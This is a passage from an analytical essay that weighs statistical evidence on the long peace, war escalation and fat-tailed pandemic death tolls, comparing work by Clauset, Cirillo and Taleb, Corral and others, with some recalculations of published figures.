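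Clauset provides a better test, using battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people, which puts it in the deadliest quarter. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He kept the starting dates of all 95 wars, gave each a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, and repeated this many times. In 62 percent of the simulated histories, at least 64 years passed with five or fewer large wars, so by this measure the long peace is ordinary.

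He also calculated when the long peace would become statistically significant. If large wars continue at the post-war rate, it will take about 100 years from 2003. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less.

The 62 percent is the chance of such a quiet period anywhere in the record, so it does not test whether large wars became rarer after 1940. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 would be about 10 percent. This is weak evidence of a decline, and weaker still because people chose the date after seeing the pattern. Clauset concludes that any change in the underlying process cannot have been dramatic. But the rate of large wars roughly halved, and a real change of that size remains possible because his test could not distinguish it from chance.

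Clauset himself suggests that wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset a real peace among European powers. The world total would then stay the same even though the risk in Europe had fallen.

Other researchers have examined whether and when the distribution of war sizes changed. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used methods designed for fat-tailed data and found breaks around 1910 and 1950, as well as in the 1830s and 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) reports that Cunen and colleagues identified 1950 and 1965 as possible breaks for interstate wars, and that van Weezel's earlier work with Spagat on a broader set of wars suggested a break around 1950.

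These results are evidence of a change that Cirillo and Taleb's tests were poorly suited to detect. But a break near 1950 does not show that the new pattern will last. The breaks at 1910 and 1950 also bracket the world wars, so they could mark the start and end of an unusually violent period rather than the beginning of an unusually peaceful one.

In Van Weezel's own study, the evidence for a decline depends heavily on whether war deaths are divided by world population. He took 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars, and treated each year from 1859 to 1970 as a possible turning point. For each year, he estimated the probability that wars above a given size made up a smaller share of all wars afterwards, and averaged it over all sizes. He considered a decline likely if this probability passed 66 percent, which still leaves about one chance in three of no decline. With raw battle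 deaths, it never exceeded 37 percent. After he divided deaths by world population, it passed 66 percent for every turning point from 1940 on and was highest for 1947.

### How wars become large

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how wars grow rather than how many occur, using annual battle deaths in civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. Wars usually become large by escalating, rather than by starting large or lasting a long time. In any further year of fighting, a war has about a 10 percent chance of becoming at least roughly twice as deadly and a 1 percent chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly. Falls of the same size are about as likely.

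Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, but Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in interstate wars. They simulated interstate wars using escalation patterns taken mostly from post-1945 civil wars, and the simulated sizes closely matched those of real interstate wars since 1823, including the largest. Simulations without escalation produced no wars that large.

The escalation data come from the long peace itself. If wars still escalate in the way that produced the world wars, the decades since 1945 offer little reassurance about how large the next interstate war could become. But the evidence is weaker than the close match suggests, because the data include only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 interstate conflicts, and the researchers got the match by making interstate wars start 20 times larger than civil wars and escalate twice as often.

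The model also applies only once a war has started. Fewer interstate wars would mean fewer chances for one to escalate, so the study is compatible with Pinker's view that war has become less likely. But it is evidence against the idea that the wars that still break out have become safer. According to Clauset and colleagues, claims of a lasting post-war trend towards fewer or smaller conflicts are still controversial.

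## Pandemics, the lognormal objection and catastrophic risk

Cirillo and Taleb finished their pandemic paper in April 2020, using the method they had built for wars. Each of the 72 epidemics on their list killed more than 1,000 people, with an average toll of 4.9 million and a median of 76,000. The Black Death killed 137.5 million people, about 39 percent of the deaths on the list and about 35 percent of the people then alive. The largest share killed by a war is 19 percent, so epidemics have come much closer than wars to the upper limit on deaths, which is the world's population.

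COVID-19 is on the list with 133,500 deaths, too few to enter the fitted tail. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues in a World Bank book, cites an estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, compared with 5.42 million reported deaths. It estimates that the virus directly caused 11 to 12 million deaths. Either estimate would make COVID-19 the sixth deadliest epidemic on the list.

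### Checking the pandemic shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb used a threshold of 200,000 deaths, which leaves 25 epidemics in the tail, and estimated ξ = 1.62 (standard error 0.52) and a scale β of 1.17 million. The accepted manuscript gives a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a sample tail mean of 13.9 million. Combining the shadow mean with the smaller epidemics raises the overall average from 4.9 to 7 million.

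The 20.1 million seems to be a mean for the wrong group of epidemics. (Calculations in this section that carry no attribution are new arithmetic from the published figures.) The scale β describes epidemics that have already passed 200,000 deaths. The manuscript also derives a smaller scale, σ = β(25/72)^ξ, or about 212,000. This one builds in the chance of passing the threshold at all, so it describes the tail of all 72 epidemics. The shadow mean formula returns about 20 million with σ and about 57 million with β:

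| Group | Sample mean (millions) | Published shadow mean (millions) | Recalculated (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics above 200,000 deaths | 13.9 | 20.1 | 57 |
| All 72 epidemics | 4.9 | 7 | 20 |

If this is right, Cirillo and Taleb compared a mean for all epidemics with the sample mean of the large ones. They then got 7 million by multiplying the mean for all epidemics by the share of large ones, even though σ already includes that share. The recalculated means are about four times the sample means instead of 1.5 times, so the apparent mistake weakens their case.

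But 25 epidemics are too few for a precise estimate. Changing ξ by one standard error in either direction, with β fixed, gives values from 14 million to 147 million, and the lower figure is no higher than the sample tail mean.

### The lognormal alternative

Álvaro Corral of the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica in Barcelona doubts that the data show a fat tail. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) fitted the same 72 tolls with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a normal bell curve. A lognormal can be extremely lopsided, but far enough out its tail falls faster than any power law. It is therefore not fat-tailed, and its mean is finite even without a ceiling on the toll.

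The lognormal fits all 72 epidemics with a p-value of 0.94, which means that the data give no reason to reject it, not that it has a 94 percent chance of being right. A pure power law fits only the 43 epidemics above about 33,000 deaths, with a much lower p-value of 0.20. When Corral tested the two against each other, the lognormal did not fit significantly better than the power law for the 21 epidemics above about 360,000 deaths, but it did once the test included smaller ones.

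The power law's fit to the 21 largest epidemics doesn't settle whether they follow one. Corral drew artificial sets of 72 epidemics from the fitted lognormal and ran the same test on them. The test also accepted a power law for these lognormal samples, on average for the largest 23 events.

Cirillo and Taleb used two graphical checks: a plot of the average excess against the threshold, and a plot of the ratio of the largest toll to the sum of all tolls. For both, Corral's lognormal datasets gave plots that he could not tell apart from the real ones. The ratio eventually goes to zero for a lognormal as events are added, but 72 events are far too few to show this when the tolls vary this widely.

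Corral's other evidence is that the tail exponent rises with the cutoff, whereas a true power law has the same exponent at every cutoff. The exponent is 0.34 when he fits a power law above 33,000 deaths, 0.45 above 360,000, and more than 1 at the highest cutoffs. I think this evidence is weaker than it looks.

A generalized Pareto distribution becomes a power law only well above its threshold, so a power-law exponent fitted to it also drifts somewhat as the cutoff changes. Fitting a pure power law to Cirillo and Taleb's curve above 360,000 deaths would give an exponent of about 0.45, the same value Corral found in the data. Only exponents clearly above 0.62 are evidence against their fit, and those are estimated from eight epidemics or fewer.

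The record is a bigger problem. Between 735 and 1485 the list has only one epidemic, the Black Death, while 11 of the 72 date from 2008 or later. Corral names ten missing Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb tested for gaps by deleting up to seven epidemics at random, 10,000 times, and still found an apparently infinite mean. But Corral points out that deleting entries from a list biased towards large epidemics doesn't remove the bias. He also tried the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, a more even record that leaves out the Black Death, and got similar results for both curves. This suggests that the results don't depend on the Black Death, but it doesn't show how unlisted epidemics would change them.

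### What to expect after a million deaths

A lognormal tail may sound like good news, but Corral shows that it isn't. He asked what final toll to expect from an epidemic that has already killed one million people, as COVID-19 had when he wrote. The lognormal's answer is 109 million, which he calls "exaggeratedly large". More than half of that comes from tolls above the world's population, because his lognormal has no ceiling. Adding one, and doing the same sum for Cirillo and Taleb's fit, gives:

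| Method | Expected final toll |
|---|---|
| Average of the 18 such epidemics on the list | 21 million |
| Lognormal, with tolls above 7.7 billion counted as 7.7 billion | 60 to 70 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's fit, with their ceiling | about 90 million |
| Lognormal without a ceiling | 109 million |
| Power law with ξ above 1 and no ceiling | infinite |

A lognormal with a ceiling still has a mean about three times the historical average. So the average of past epidemics can be far too low an estimate of the true mean, even if Corral is right about the shape of the tail.

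Corral also thinks a power law is plausible on theoretical grounds. In the simplest model of contagion, a branching process, each case infects some average number of others. The outbreak stays small if that number is below one, and either dies out early or grows until something stops it if the number is above one. If the number is exactly one, the final sizes follow a power law with α = 1/2. Real epidemics may move towards one, because people take precautions when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall. An α of 1/2 means a ξ of 2, which is within one standard error of Cirillo and Taleb's 1.62. Corral stresses that the model is highly idealised, and that superspreading could give a larger α, meaning a thinner tail.

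*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) presents a second mechanism. Deaths grow exponentially, so small differences in the growth rate become huge differences in the toll. Suppose the toll is X = e^r, where r is the growth rate multiplied by the time it lasts. If r follows an exponential distribution with parameter λ, then P(X > x) = P(r > log x) = x^(−λ), which is a power law. But if r follows a normal distribution, X is lognormal. The dispute over the tail is therefore about how often epidemics grow extremely fast or for extremely long, and 72 final tolls contain little information about that.

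### Precaution and the exchange with Ioannidis

Taleb had called for precaution before there was much data to fit. In *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*, a note dated 26 January, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) argued for temporarily reducing travel and other contact, because this would help whatever the virus's properties turned out to be. In March the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were "making decisions without reliable data". He and Taleb debated the point that summer in an exchange connected with the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

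Taleb and his co-authors object first to single-number forecasts. In their own fit, half of the epidemics that pass one million deaths would end below about 4 million, yet the average would be about 90 million. A forecast of 4 million would leave out most of the danger, while a forecast of 90 million would nearly always be wrong. They conclude that policy should prepare for the extremes, as Dutch dyke builders do.

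They also don't think that waiting for better data helps much. Most new observations come from the ordinary part of the distribution, and by the time an extreme one arrives it is too late to act. In his opening statement, Taleb (2020) argues that more uncertainty makes the decision easier, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane. In the joint paper, they limit this argument to risks that multiply and can threaten a whole system. They recommend early and fairly cheap measures such as traveller quarantines, limits on superspreading events and masks. They describe lockdowns as the consequence of not having acted early.

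Ioannidis and colleagues compared the risk of dying from COVID-19 for people under 65 in most of the worst-hit places with the risk of dying while driving 13 to 101 miles a day. Taleb and colleagues answer that one car crash doesn't cause more crashes, whereas one infection can cause thousands. I find this convincing because, when deaths are connected, we can't infer much from a low risk to each person about how large the total could become.

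Taleb and colleagues are less convincing on selection bias. Ioannidis objected that the 72 epidemics leave out "tens of millions of outbreaks" with a couple of deaths each. They reply that extreme value theory uses large events by design, and that nine random selections of 30 epidemics from the list all gave similar tail exponents. The first reply is correct for estimating ξ. But someone deciding how to respond to a new outbreak with a few dozen deaths also needs to know how often such outbreaks become large, and estimating that requires counting the ones that stayed small. The second reply fails because, as Corral pointed out, random selections from a biased list share its bias.

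The pilot analogy also works mainly because passengers lose little by getting off a plane. Taleb and colleagues say that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when averages are unreliable, but they still weigh costs in preferring masks and border checks to lockdowns. Their case for cheap early action doesn't depend on a power law or any particular shadow mean. They use a lognormal distribution in which 85 percent of outcomes fall below the mean to show how misleading a typical outcome can be.

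### Reading the fits as forecasts of catastrophe

Someone worried about human extinction might want to take the war fit further and read off the chance of a truly enormous war. It does give an answer:

| Share of humanity killed | Chance per war above the threshold |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 1 in 440 |
| More than 90% | 1 in 930 |
| More than 99% | 1 in 1,440 |

The pandemic fit gives about 1 in 240 for an epidemic above 200,000 deaths to kill more than half of humanity.

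No observation directly supports any of these numbers, and the record can hardly rule them out. If all 565 conflicts on Cirillo and Taleb's list had passed the threshold, and each had a 1 in 440 chance of killing half of humanity, there would still be a 28 percent chance that none did. Moving ξ by up to two standard errors changes the 1 in 440 estimate to between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,200. Cutting the tail off sharply at the world's population, instead of tapering it smoothly, changes the estimate to about 1 in 1,000.

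The last two rows of the table are stranger, since almost a third of the wars that kill half of humanity go on to kill more than 99 percent. This comes entirely from the transformation, not from anything about weapons or strategy. The transformation takes every toll from the far end of an unlimited tail and places it just below the ceiling.

Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, found the same pile-up in the pandemic model and calls it "clearly unphysical". He kept α at 0.617 and tried other ways of bending the tail. The average toll of epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.6 million to 25.7 million, with Cirillo and Taleb's taper at the top. (His figures assume a pure power law from 200,000 deaths upwards, so they are comparable with each other but not with the 57 million above.)

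Some of his alternatives are hard to believe, since the lowest figure comes from a tail that starts to fall off exponentially at around 1 percent of the world's population, and the Black Death killed 35 percent. The remaining estimates still span a wide range. Physicists would normally use simulations or separate populations of different sizes to work out how the cutoff grows with the size of the system. Nobody knows this relationship for epidemics, and Corral concludes that it is "pointless" to calculate the mean and that people should measure risk some other way.

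### What other risk analysts do

Later researchers have adopted the fat tail more readily than the shadow mean. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and treatments later changed how epidemics ended. They measured intensity (deaths per year as a share of world population) and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1.40, which agrees well with Cirillo and Taleb's 1.62. They chose intensity partly because it has no upper limit, so they could avoid what they call "ad hoc assumptions" near such a limit.

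They also let the number of epidemics per year change over time, and it varied ninefold. At the rate of 2000 to 2019, they expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza about once in 880 years and one like COVID-19 about once in 129 years. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) raised these figures from 400 and 59 years. The fitted ξ was 1.40 both times, so knowing the shape of the tail didn't prevent a twofold error in how often they expected disasters to happen.

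The World Bank chapter by Madhav and colleagues cites Cirillo and Taleb on the importance of tail risk, but uses simulations rather than extrapolating from a curve fitted to past death tolls, because Madhav and colleagues consider the historical record too sparse and patchy for that. They simulate the next year 100,000 times, modelling how viruses jump from animals to people, how they spread through travel and how public health measures affect them. They estimate an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, and a 2 to 3 percent annual chance of one as deadly as COVID-19. *Global health 2050*, a report on halving premature deaths, uses their work in its discussion of pandemic risk.

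Simulation doesn't remove the uncertainty about the far tail. Madhav and colleagues note that a truly massive pandemic might bring a much stronger response than they assume, or a total collapse of society. They give no confidence interval for their estimate of 2.5 million because one would suggest false precision. They regard the estimate as a lower bound, since it leaves out laboratory accidents, deliberate releases and unknown pathogens.

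To compare the shadow mean with an annual figure like this, one has to multiply it by the number of large epidemics per year. Cirillo and Taleb's list has 25 above the threshold in about 2,450 years, or one a century. It has 12 since 1800, or 13 if COVID-19 is counted at its later toll, and that is about one every 17 years. With a shadow mean of 57 million, the first rate gives about 0.6 million deaths a year and the second about 3.4 million. The second result is fairly close to the simulated figure, but this is partly luck, because the list also includes plague and cholera.

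Other analysts treat the influence of a single huge event as a flaw. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) criticises an estimate that outbreaks since 1918 have killed an average of 3.3 million people a year, because the 1918 influenza raises the average almost tenfold and happened before antibiotics. If tolls are fat-tailed, one event should dominate the average, and leaving it out would make the estimate worse. But if medicine has made a repeat of 1918 less deadly, an average that counts it at full weight is too high for today, and fitting a tail to the same tolls wouldn't correct that.
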